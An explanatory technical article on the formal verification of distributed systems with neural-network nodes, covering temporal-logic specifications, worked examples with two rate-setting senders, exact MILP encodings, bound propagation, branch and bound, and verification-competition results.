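# Formal verification of distributed systems with neural-network nodes

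## What is a distributed system with learned nodes, and why is it hard to verify?

A distributed system is a set of components that coordinate by exchanging messages or sharing data. Examples include cloud databases, phone networks and fleets of coordinated drones. In some distributed systems, a trained neural network now computes the decisions of one or more components. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a program that searches for the proof, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation the proof covers. Researchers have worked for decades on verifying conventional distributed systems, and more recently on single neural networks. Systems that combine the two are harder to verify than either, and the results so far are few and mostly small in scale.

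### Nodes, messages and schedules

*A brief introduction to distributed systems* (Van Steen and Tanenbaum, 2016) calls the components of a distributed system "nodes", whether they are machines or programs. Each node has its own state and acts on what it observes and on the messages it receives. A learned node uses a trained neural network to compute its decisions. The environment is everything outside the nodes that they both observe and affect, such as the airspace that drones share, the queue of data at a router, or a folder of files that several programs edit.

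Message delay distinguishes distributed systems from ordinary programs. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, counted a system as distributed if message delay is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. The nodes have no common clock, so it may be impossible to tell from inside the system which of two events came first. Lamport therefore replaced clock time with a relation called "happened before". Event a happened before event b if both occur in the same node and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from a to b. If neither event happened before the other, the two are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

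The schedule is the order in which nodes act and messages arrive. It usually depends on how busy each processor is and how long each message takes, so it can differ from one run to the next. Verification methods mostly treat the schedule as nondeterministic, which means that any of several events may happen next, without assigned probabilities, and a proof must cover them all.

Nodes also fail, but rarely all at once, so part of the system stops while the rest continues, sometimes without detecting the failure. A node may crash or a message may get lost. In a Byzantine fault, a node shows different symptoms to different observers, so the healthy nodes may not agree on whether it has failed. Lamport observed that failure has a meaning only in the context of physical time. In practice, a node waiting for a reply needs a time limit, which a healthy but slow node can exceed.

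### Where learned nodes occur

Drones, robots and cars can use learned controllers, often small neural networks that turn measured positions and speeds into steering commands. Proving that one such machine avoids fixed obstacles is already difficult. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) points out that with several machines, the region a machine must avoid also moves, under the control of another neural network. The paper's method checks the machines in pairs, and it demonstrates this with up to 10 machines.

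Computer networks contain learned components that set sending rates, allocate radio capacity or choose video quality. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) examines several such systems, including Pensieve. Pensieve uses measurements such as the amount of video already buffered and the recent download speed to pick one of six bitrates, from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Orca, another learned component, adjusts the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) added random noise of at most 5% to Orca's delay measurements. Orca then kept the window small even when delays were low, and left much of the link idle. It had been trained on a large but finite set of network conditions.

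The newest kind of distributed system with learned nodes is a team of language models, in which several models, or several copies of one, divide up a job such as writing a program. The literature usually calls each node an "agent". According to *CoAgent* (2026), Claude Code runs parallel teams of sub-agents, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that such teams share the core structure of a distributed system: each agent has only its own local context, the agents exchange messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can make mistakes. However, the agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, whereas a conventional protocol fixes what every message means.

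### Two senders on one link

A small system can show what goes wrong. Two senders share a link that can carry 10 units of data per second. Each receives the other's rate m in a message and sets its own rate to ReLU(10 − m), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. This single-neuron network implements a sensible-looking rule, which is to use whatever capacity the other sender leaves free. Both senders start at 4 units per second.

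Suppose they update at the same moment. Each has received a 4, so each moves to 6, and the total is 12. Each then receives a 6 and drops back to 4. The rates alternate between (4,4) and (6,6) forever, and the total exceeds the limit at every second step.

Now suppose the senders take turns, and every message arrives before the next update. The first sender has received a 4 and moves to 6, then the second, having received a 6, stays at 4. The rates settle at (6,4), a total of 10.

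Taking turns doesn't help if messages arrive late. If the second sender updates before it receives the message that the first has moved to 6, it uses the old value of 4 and also moves to 6, so the total is 12 again. In Lamport's terms, the two updates are concurrent, even if one happens earlier in physical time.

Checking one network alone would reveal nothing wrong. Suppose the local property is that any input from 4 to 10 must give an output from 0 to 6. The network has this property, and every input in both schedules lies in that range. It also has a stricter property, that for any received rate m from 0 to 10, the sender's new rate plus m is exactly 10. Each sender therefore keeps to the limit according to the information it has. But that information is out of date by the time the new rate takes effect, so the system can still exceed the limit even though each network is correct.

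Language models that write code together run into the same problem. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. The program is broken even though each agent did its own job correctly. Database engineers call this a stale read. Language models are especially prone to it because they may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a file and writing one, while the reading and writing take milliseconds.

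Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five copies of a model twenty programming subtasks, and either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents claim them. Agents that claimed their own subtasks edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on. Their teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work, and at the median they were slower than a single agent. The models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may well coordinate better, but no model can account for a change it has no way of knowing about.

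### What proof adds to testing

A test runs the system once, under whatever schedule happens to occur. If the two senders always took turns on a developer's computer, every test there would pass.

Model checking covers the other schedules. It automatically searches every behaviour of a model of the system for a violation of the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For the two senders, the whole search fits in a table. Each row starts from a pair of rates, and the columns give the next pair, depending on which senders update. The table assumes that messages are always fresh.

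| Rates now | Only the first updates | Only the second updates | Both update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | (6,4) | (4,6) | (6,6) |
| (6,4) | (6,4) | (6,4) | (6,4) |
| (4,6) | (4,6) | (4,6) | (4,6) |
| (6,6) | (4,6) | (6,4) | (4,4) |

Every schedule keeps the system within these four pairs. One of them, (6,6), violates the limit. The system can reach it from the start in one step, and that run is a counterexample, meaning a concrete run that violates the specification. If a lock lets only one sender update at a time, the last column disappears and the system can no longer reach (6,6) from the start. The three pairs it can still reach all satisfy the limit, which proves that the system satisfies it in runs of any length.

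"The total never exceeds 10" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "The rates eventually settle" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Two senders that always update together violate both properties.

On real systems the search is much larger and can find bugs that people miss. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes one in DynamoDB, a large database. Amazon's engineers had already put the design through reviews, informal proofs, stress tests and tests with simulated message loss. A model checker then found a bug that all of these had missed. The database could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps was interleaved with other work. The shortest run that exposed the bug had 35 steps. The engineer in charge was convinced that more work with conventional methods would not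 have found it, though this is the company's account of its own success.

A low failure rate in tests also does not prove that a system cannot fail. In a deadlock, for example, several nodes each hold a resource that another needs, and all of them wait forever. *DPBench* (2026) tested language models that claim shared resources at the same time, and found that three rounds of discussion beforehand cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 0%. Deadlock could still occur in an untested run. An old rule from concurrent computing prevents it by numbering the resources and requiring every node to claim them in increasing order. In a circular wait, each node would hold one resource and wait for another with a higher number, which is impossible because the numbers cannot keep rising all the way round a circle. This proof does not depend on discussion between the nodes, but it assumes that they follow the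 rule, and a language model may not.

Every proof rests on assumptions about the system's environment. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* writes the verification task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M, in the environment E, satisfies the property P. If the real environment does something that E leaves out, such as delivering a message late, the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to include in P. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* describes "metastable" failures, in which a brief overload pushes a system into a state that it cannot leave without intervention. Clients that keep retrying their requests are enough to cause one. These failures do not fit neatly under safety or liveness, and Amazon's engineers use simulation to study them.

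### Why learned nodes make it harder

Three difficulties recur: the size of each network, the number of joint behaviours, and the lack of a written rule for what a network should do.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU neuron is either active or outputs zero, and the network computes a different linear formula for each combination of these states. A controller with 100 such neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023), Kouvaros notes that checking a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs is NP-complete, which means that the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. Tools can do better in practice, and Kouvaros reports that one went in four years from handling networks of a few thousand neurons to handling networks of millions. Large language models are still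 far beyond that scale.

A system's possible joint behaviours grow in number faster than its nodes. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the nodes, a problem called state-space explosion. Adding nodes also increases the number of possible schedules, or orders in which the nodes act. If each node acts ten times, and only one acts at a time, two nodes have 184,756 possible schedules and three have more than 5 trillion.

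Neural networks make this worse, because the output of one becomes part of the input of another, step after step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines such a system as a loop. Each agent observes part of the environment and computes an action from what it has observed so far. Together, the actions determine a set of possible next states. A direct encoding of two 100-neuron controllers over ten steps has to represent 2,000 neurons and the links between them. The two senders visit only four pairs of rates, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so a real controller's environment has infinitely many states and no table can list them. The general problem is undecidable for runs of unlimited length, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance, however long it runs.

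The missing rule is a different kind of difficulty, because faster computers don't help with it. Engineers can usually write down what a conventional node must do. Lamport specified the sharing of a single resource in three sentences: a node that holds the resource must release it before another node can get it; the system must grant requests in the order in which nodes make them; and if every holder eventually releases the resource, every request must eventually succeed. Nobody can write such a specification for Pensieve. As Zangooei and colleagues explain, the best action in a given state is unknown before training, and the controller has to learn it by trial. They therefore check how a controller's decisions change with its inputs. For instance, a congestion controller should not send faster when more packets go missing. These checks are useful, but a controller could pass all of them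 and still perform badly. For a language model told to tidy up a program, even a partial rule is hard to write.

An alternative is to state requirements for the whole system instead of for a single network. For example, we can require that the link never carries more than 10, that two drones never collide, or that no agent overwrites another's work. These requirements are short, and people can agree on them. But they concern what the nodes do together, and as the example of the two senders showed, checking each network by itself does not prove that the system meets them.

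## What does it mean for such a system to be correct?

A system can be correct only relative to a specification, which is a requirement such as "the drones never collide" written in a form that a program can check. For a system with learned nodes, specifications can describe the outputs of a single network, the messages and locks through which nodes coordinate, and the physical world they act on. Most of the formulas are short, but choosing the right one is hard, and for some requirements nobody knows how to write one.

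### The outputs of one node

Most properties of a single network f have this form:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The property holds if, for every input x that satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q. The first property of the two senders fits this pattern, since any received rate m from 4 to 10 must give an output from 0 to 6. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from ACAS Xu, a neural controller that helps an aircraft avoid others. It takes five measurements of distance, angle and speed, and outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Under Property 3, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". P restricts each of the five measurements to a range, and Q requires the advisory to be one of the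 four turns.

Local robustness is the requirement that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Around a chosen input x̂, it is:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small constants that the engineer picks. For a sender that computes ReLU(10 − m), an error of 0.5 in the received rate changes the output by at most 0.5, so the property holds everywhere with ε = δ = 0.5. Robustness is meant to exclude failures like Orca's poor performance under 5% noise.

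Robustness is popular partly because engineers can specify it without knowing the right answer. That also makes it weak, since a network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly robust. It is also a local property, which engineers usually check around training examples because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the inputs a network will receive in use are rarely defined precisely.

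Neither formula involves time, messages or a second node. In early 2025, the standard language for specifying such properties for verification tools could not refer to two networks at once.

### Requirements over time

Requirements for a whole system concern its runs, the sequences of states it can pass through. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few symbols to ordinary propositional logic to describe runs. G φ means that φ holds now and in every later state, and F φ means that φ holds now or in some later state. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

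If x and y are the rates of the two senders, the safety property "the total never exceeds 10" is G(x + y ≤ 10). A finite piece of a run is enough to violate it, because once the total has reached 12, nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

A typical liveness property is G(request → F grant), meaning that every request is eventually followed by a grant. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the grant might still come. Liveness therefore tends to depend on assumptions about the schedule.

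Suppose each sender moves only halfway towards the capacity that the other leaves free, so that x becomes (x + ReLU(10 − y))/2, and y changes in the same way. Both start at 4 and messages are always fresh. If one sender updates, the gap between the total and 10 halves. If both update together, the gap closes. The total therefore never exceeds 10 under any schedule, so the safety property that failed for the original senders holds.

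But the total approaches 10 only if somebody updates. In a schedule where both senders stop acting, it stays at 8 forever. To exclude such schedules, engineers add a fairness assumption as a premise:

G F update → F G(x + y ≥ 9.9)

If updates keep happening, the total eventually stays at 9.9 or more. Five updates are enough, since they shrink the initial gap of 2 to at most 0.0625.

In LTL, the pattern F G expresses stability, meaning that the system reaches the target and stays there. The reverse pattern, G F, is much weaker because it only requires the system to be at the target again and again. When the original senders always update together, their total alternates between 8 and 12. They satisfy G F(x + y ≤ 10) because the total is 8 in every second state, but they violate F G(x + y ≤ 10) because it keeps returning to 12. Similarly, a drone that keeps crossing its landing pad satisfies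 G F(on the pad) without ever landing.

For physical machines, even F G ("eventually always") is often too weak, because "eventually" allows any delay, including one longer than the battery lasts. Adding a deadline, such as "lands within 30 seconds", fixes this. It also turns the requirement into a safety property, since a 30-second run can now violate it.

### Sharing, waiting and agreeing

Mutual exclusion means that two nodes never use the same resource at once. If c₁ and c₂ stand for "node 1 is using it" and "node 2 is using it", the formula is G ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A system that never lets anyone use the resource satisfies this perfectly, so designers pair it with a liveness property. Lamport's third rule, that every request succeeds as long as holders always release the resource, does that job:

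G(busy → F free) → G(request → F grant)

Freedom from deadlock means that in every state the system can reach, some node can still act. This property concerns what is possible, whereas an LTL formula concerns one run at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, adds A for "in every future" and E for "in some future". With X for "in the next state", deadlock freedom is AG EX true, which means that every reachable state has at least one next step. Two language models deadlock if each has locked a file that the other is waiting for.

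A stronger requirement is AG EF idle, which means that the system can return to its idle state from any state it reaches. LTL has no equivalent formula. Neither CTL formula guarantees progress, though. Two agents could keep releasing and reclaiming their locks in step forever without finishing anything, and only a liveness property excludes that.

Agreement applies when nodes must settle on one value, for example which of two drones goes first through a gap. The formula is G((d₁ ∧ d₂) → v₁ = v₂), where d₁ means that node 1 has decided and v₁ is its decision. Nodes that never decide would satisfy it, and so would nodes that always pick the same fixed value. A full specification therefore also requires every node to decide eventually and to choose a value that some node proposed. If Byzantine faults are possible, these requirements cover only the healthy nodes.

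Data consistency means that nodes work from the same data, which mutual exclusion does not ensure. The agent that renamed a helper function and the agent whose program called it were writing to different files, so a lock on each file would not have helped. A suitable property is G(write → versions read = current versions), which means that whenever an agent writes, everything it relied on has not changed since the agent read it.

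Other definitions of consistency are stricter or looser, and someone has to choose one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses the example of a queue that several processes share. The property to prove might be that items leave in the order they arrived, that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant, or something else. The proof also depends on whether memory can run out. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in saying that such choices need experts, but the example is fair.

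### What a group can enforce, and how likely failure is

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the group of nodes A can choose its actions so that φ holds whatever the other nodes do. Suppose three senders share the link of capacity 10, and each can send at any rate up to 6. One sender cannot keep the total within 10 alone, because even if it stops sending, the other two can reach 12. Any two senders can do so by keeping their joint rate to 4, since the third adds at most 6. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10) is true, while the same formula with only sender 1 in the brackets is false.

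A proof in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) that a group of nodes can achieve a goal establishes only that a successful strategy exists. A trained network follows one particular strategy, which may be a different one. ATL is also useful for security, because it can express whether a group of compromised nodes can force a failure.

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "in every future" and "in some future" with a bound on probability. Take the original senders again, both starting at 4, and suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that they update together. Otherwise exactly one of them updates, and the rates settle at a total of 10. The probability that the total ever exceeds 10 is then 1%, so this formula is true:

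P≤0.01 [F(x + y > 10)]

If each connection reset has a 1% chance of causing an overload, and the connection resets a hundred times a day, the chance of at least one overload during the day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the resets are independent. A bound on the probability of failure is therefore of little use unless it states the period it covers. For most real schedules, nobody has a reliable figure to use in place of the 1%.

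### Who could write these formulas down

Protocol designers have for decades written formulas that define correctness for locks, decisions and versions of data. These formulas stay the same when a node is a neural network, because they do not depend on how a node chooses its actions.

Someone who knows the application has to set the limits on a network's outputs. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote its original nine properties, which they could do because each input is a physical quantity with a known meaning. Even then, engineers think in metres and degrees while the network receives rescaled numbers, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. A yes-or-no input becomes 0 or 1, but to save time, verification tools often allow every value in between, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. A tool may then report a counterexample that could never occur.

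The paper proposes a proof in three steps. The first shows that the network has a property stated in terms of its own numerical values. The second shows that this property, combined with the conversions between those values and physical quantities, implies a property in physical terms. The third shows that the physical property is enough for the surrounding program to meet its requirement. In a distributed system, the third step also has to account for every other node.

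Requirements on the physical world can be the easiest to state. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop held by researchers in control, machine learning and formal methods, gives the example of a quadrotor that must not hit the ceiling. If the ceiling is 3 metres up and h is the height of the drone's highest point, the requirement is G(h < 3). Proving it requires a model of how the drone moves, which is work for control engineers. "Avoid harm" is much harder to state, partly because harm depends on the situation. The workshop's participants noted that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

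### Requirements with no formula

"Recognises a pedestrian" is the standard example of a requirement that nobody can formalise. It looks easy enough:

∀x: pedestrian(x) ⇒ f(x) = "pedestrian"

The predicate pedestrian(x) is hard to specify because it must define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian. If someone could write that definition, they would not need the network. Labelled photographs give the right answer only for those photographs, and robustness extends it only to almost identical images.

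Engineers can instead state the requirement for the whole car, for instance that it always stays at least a metre from any person. This can be written as a formula, G(d ≥ 1), but much of the difficulty moves to the model of the environment. To prove the formula, that model must specify which camera images a street with a pedestrian in it can produce. Nodes that receive positions as numbers avoid this problem, which is one reason why so much of the research on proofs for several machines concerns drones and aircraft that are assumed to know each other's positions.

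Other requirements can be written as formulas, but the people who understand them can't write logic. Language models could translate for these people. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that specification is the bottleneck in verifying language-model agents. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

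That figure is from 2024 and is out of date. The benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), asks models to translate English descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a language that planning programs read. It then checks whether each translation describes the same problem as a reference version, allowing for different wording. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task. Many errors came from adding object types that the supplied planning domain did not have, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the given notation.

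*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93.2% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 96.7%, compared with 18.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language, and all six were more than 92% correct.

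Translation now mostly works for simple goals, but it is less clear how well it works for the requirements of a distributed system, which involve time and several nodes. When Rosa and colleagues moved to planning problems with durations and quantities, at most 25% of translations matched the reference exactly, even from the two stronger models. This figure understates the models' ability, because a correct translation can differ from the reference, but nobody knows how many of the other translations were correct. It is not safe to let a model do the checking either. When GPT-4.1-mini judged whether translations were faithful, it agreed with the researchers in 13 of 24 cases, about the rate expected from random guessing.

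A mistake in translating a requirement into temporal logic can make a proof worthless. Suppose "the total never exceeds 10" is translated as G F(x + y ≤ 10), which requires only that the total be at most 10 infinitely often. The original senders, whose total alternates between 8 and 12, satisfy that formula. A model checker would correctly report that it holds, even though the link would be overloaded half the time.

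The model of the system can be wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which had little relation to etcd's code, so a correct proof about that model could still miss every bug in etcd. Across the leading language models tested, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformance to the real program.

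### Are these proofs about the world?

Some critics of formal verification for AI object more generally that a proof applies only to a model of the system and its surroundings. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a street, a human body or a conversation, or can measure the starting state of one in enough detail to predict what follows. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the machine they received is the one in the proof. These critics accept that formal methods can find bugs in software, but they don't expect strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world any time soon.

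A property proved for a neural network may fail when the network runs, because most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which the rounded network violates a property that a tool had proved for the exact one.

Advocates of provably safe AI accept that proofs are about models, but think the critics draw the wrong conclusion. Engineers don't need an algorithm that can verify every possible program, which is impossible, because they can choose designs that are easy to verify and refuse to deploy the others. Bridge designers similarly keep bridges safe by following rules based on well-tested models and staying within the limits of those models. If an attacker exploits something that a model leaves out, system designers can add it to the model. The best evidence for this position is software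 such as seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out, though, that this took years of expert work on the specification.

The senders that move halfway illustrate both positions. The proof that their total never exceeds 10 assumed fresh messages. If messages to the second sender are late, the first sender can update twice, from 4 to 5 and then to 5.5. The second still has the first's old value of 4, so it moves to 5. The total is then 10.5, which overloads the link even though the proof was valid.

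A designer who wants a stronger guarantee can cap each sender at 5, whatever its neural network outputs. The total then cannot exceed 10 under any schedule or delay, and the proof no longer depends on what the neural networks compute. However, half the link stays idle when one sender has nothing to send.

How far this approach can go depends on whether the designer's model of the environment is broad enough to include what really happens. For messages, this is often possible because the model can allow any delay, so nobody has to measure delays. For drones, the model needs limits on wind and sensor error. The guarantee lasts only while those limits hold, but the drone can check some of them in flight. For language models that advise people, the environment model would have to include what people do with the advice, and it is hard to see what limits on that anyone could justify.

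## How is a single neural network verified?

Capping each sender at 5 made its neural network irrelevant to the proof. Most designers can't do that without losing the benefit of using a network, so they need a proof about the network's outputs. Verification tools produce such proofs by combining fast but often inconclusive approximate bounds with an exact search, which can be very slow.

### The query

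As in the previous section, a query requires the network's output to satisfy a condition for every input in some set. The set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output violates the condition (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. This kind of query covers one decision, so controllers that act repeatedly and groups of networks that affect each other need larger queries.

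In a ReLU network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies ReLU to the sum. The weights rarely mean anything to a reader. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows two small networks of the same shape. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.03, and what it computes is unclear, but a verifier treats both networks the same way.

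A network with two neurons is enough to show the methods:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), for x from 0 to 1

The value of y never exceeds 1.5, because it falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at x = 1. A verifier has to establish this bound from the formula.

### An exact encoding

Write z for a neuron's value before ReLU and v for its output. The encoding uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as z can ever be in either direction:

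v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ M·a, v ≤ z + M·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force v = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. If a = 0, the first and third force v = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. The four constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. Everything else in the network is linear, so the whole query becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for MILPs.

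In the example, both z values stay between −1 and 1, so M = 1 works. The solver looks for the largest possible y. If only the first neuron is active, x is at least 0.5 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The two remaining combinations are possible only at x = 0.5, where y = 0. The maximum is 1, so the property holds.

Solvers try to avoid checking every combination. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose maximum is at least as large as the true one. With M = 1, this shortcut gives y ≤ 1, which answers the question, but with M = 10 it gives only y ≤ 10, which is too loose to answer it, even though the encoding is still correct. It therefore helps to work out beforehand how large each z can get, so that M can be kept small.

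### Bound propagation

The simplest way to verify a single network is to propagate intervals through it, layer by layer. In the two senders' network, ReLU(10 − m), if m is between 4 and 10, then 10 − m is between 0 and 6, and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. This proves the local property from the first section with two subtractions and no search.

The interval method does worse on the new example. Each neuron's z lies between −1 and 1, so each output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method returns "unknown". The sum can't reach 2, because the first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. The interval method misses this because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x. Its result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and some impossible ones.

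A method called CROWN keeps track of x by using straight lines instead of intervals. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2, so the first neuron's output is at most x and the second's is at most 1 − x. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

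The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of lines for some of the intermediate layers. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 on a 256×4 (width by depth) image classifier and by up to 792 on the 256×6 version, which made the latter too loose to be useful. Both methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to reach an answer.

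### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and recompute them on each part. Suppose it uses only interval bounds and splits the example at x = 0.5. When x ≤ 0.5, the first neuron is always zero and the second is at most 1. When x ≥ 0.5, the second is always zero and the first is at most 1. So y ≤ 1 on each half, which proves the property because the halves cover every input.

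The choice of split affects only the amount of work. A split at 0.2 gives y ≤ 1 on the left part and y ≤ 1.6 on the right, so the right part needs another split. Splitting cannot prove a false property, such as "y is at most 0.9", so verifiers also test individual inputs. Here x = 1 gives y = 1, which is a counterexample.

Splitting the inputs works well if there are only a few of them, but it may never finish. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a naive verifier can keep subdividing a region on a decision boundary and get "unknown" every time. For images, which have thousands of inputs, tools usually split on a neuron instead, with one case for z ≥ 0 and another for z < 0. A network has finitely many neurons, so this search must end, at least in theory. Neurons whose bounds already show that they are always active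 or always zero don't need to be split.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines line-based bounds with neuron splits. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and can process up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

### What NP-completeness means in practice

As mentioned in the first section, this problem is NP-complete, because a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a long list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each input x we also add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every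 ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

That rules out a guarantee of speed, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular network will take to verify. The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, includes 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them.

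Running times are hard to predict in practice. The same report describes 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 95% finished, but the timeout rate ranged from 1.3% for one classifier to 14.3% for another. A network's size is a poor predictor of running time, because the neurons that matter are those whose state the bounds don't determine. One benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more such neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

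For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, a complete method may not exist. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that deciding verification queries exactly for networks with such functions is equivalent to a question the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which was still open when they wrote. If the user accepts a small error in the answer, the problem is NP-complete again.

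### How large a network can the tools handle?

VNN-COMP is the best evidence on scale because the organisers run every tool themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, though almost a third of those queries concerned very small text classifiers. These are some of its results from Ladner and colleagues:

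| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | about 30 s on average | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
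| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller from the previous section, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 queries, and α,β-CROWN often needs about two seconds.

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters suggest, because the properties cover only small changes to one image, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The drone benchmark uses a tiny network, but its queries cover whole regions of states, and no tool outside the top two settled more than 9 of the 80. The drone benchmark is more relevant to a learned node in a distributed system, since the node has to behave well in every situation it may meet.

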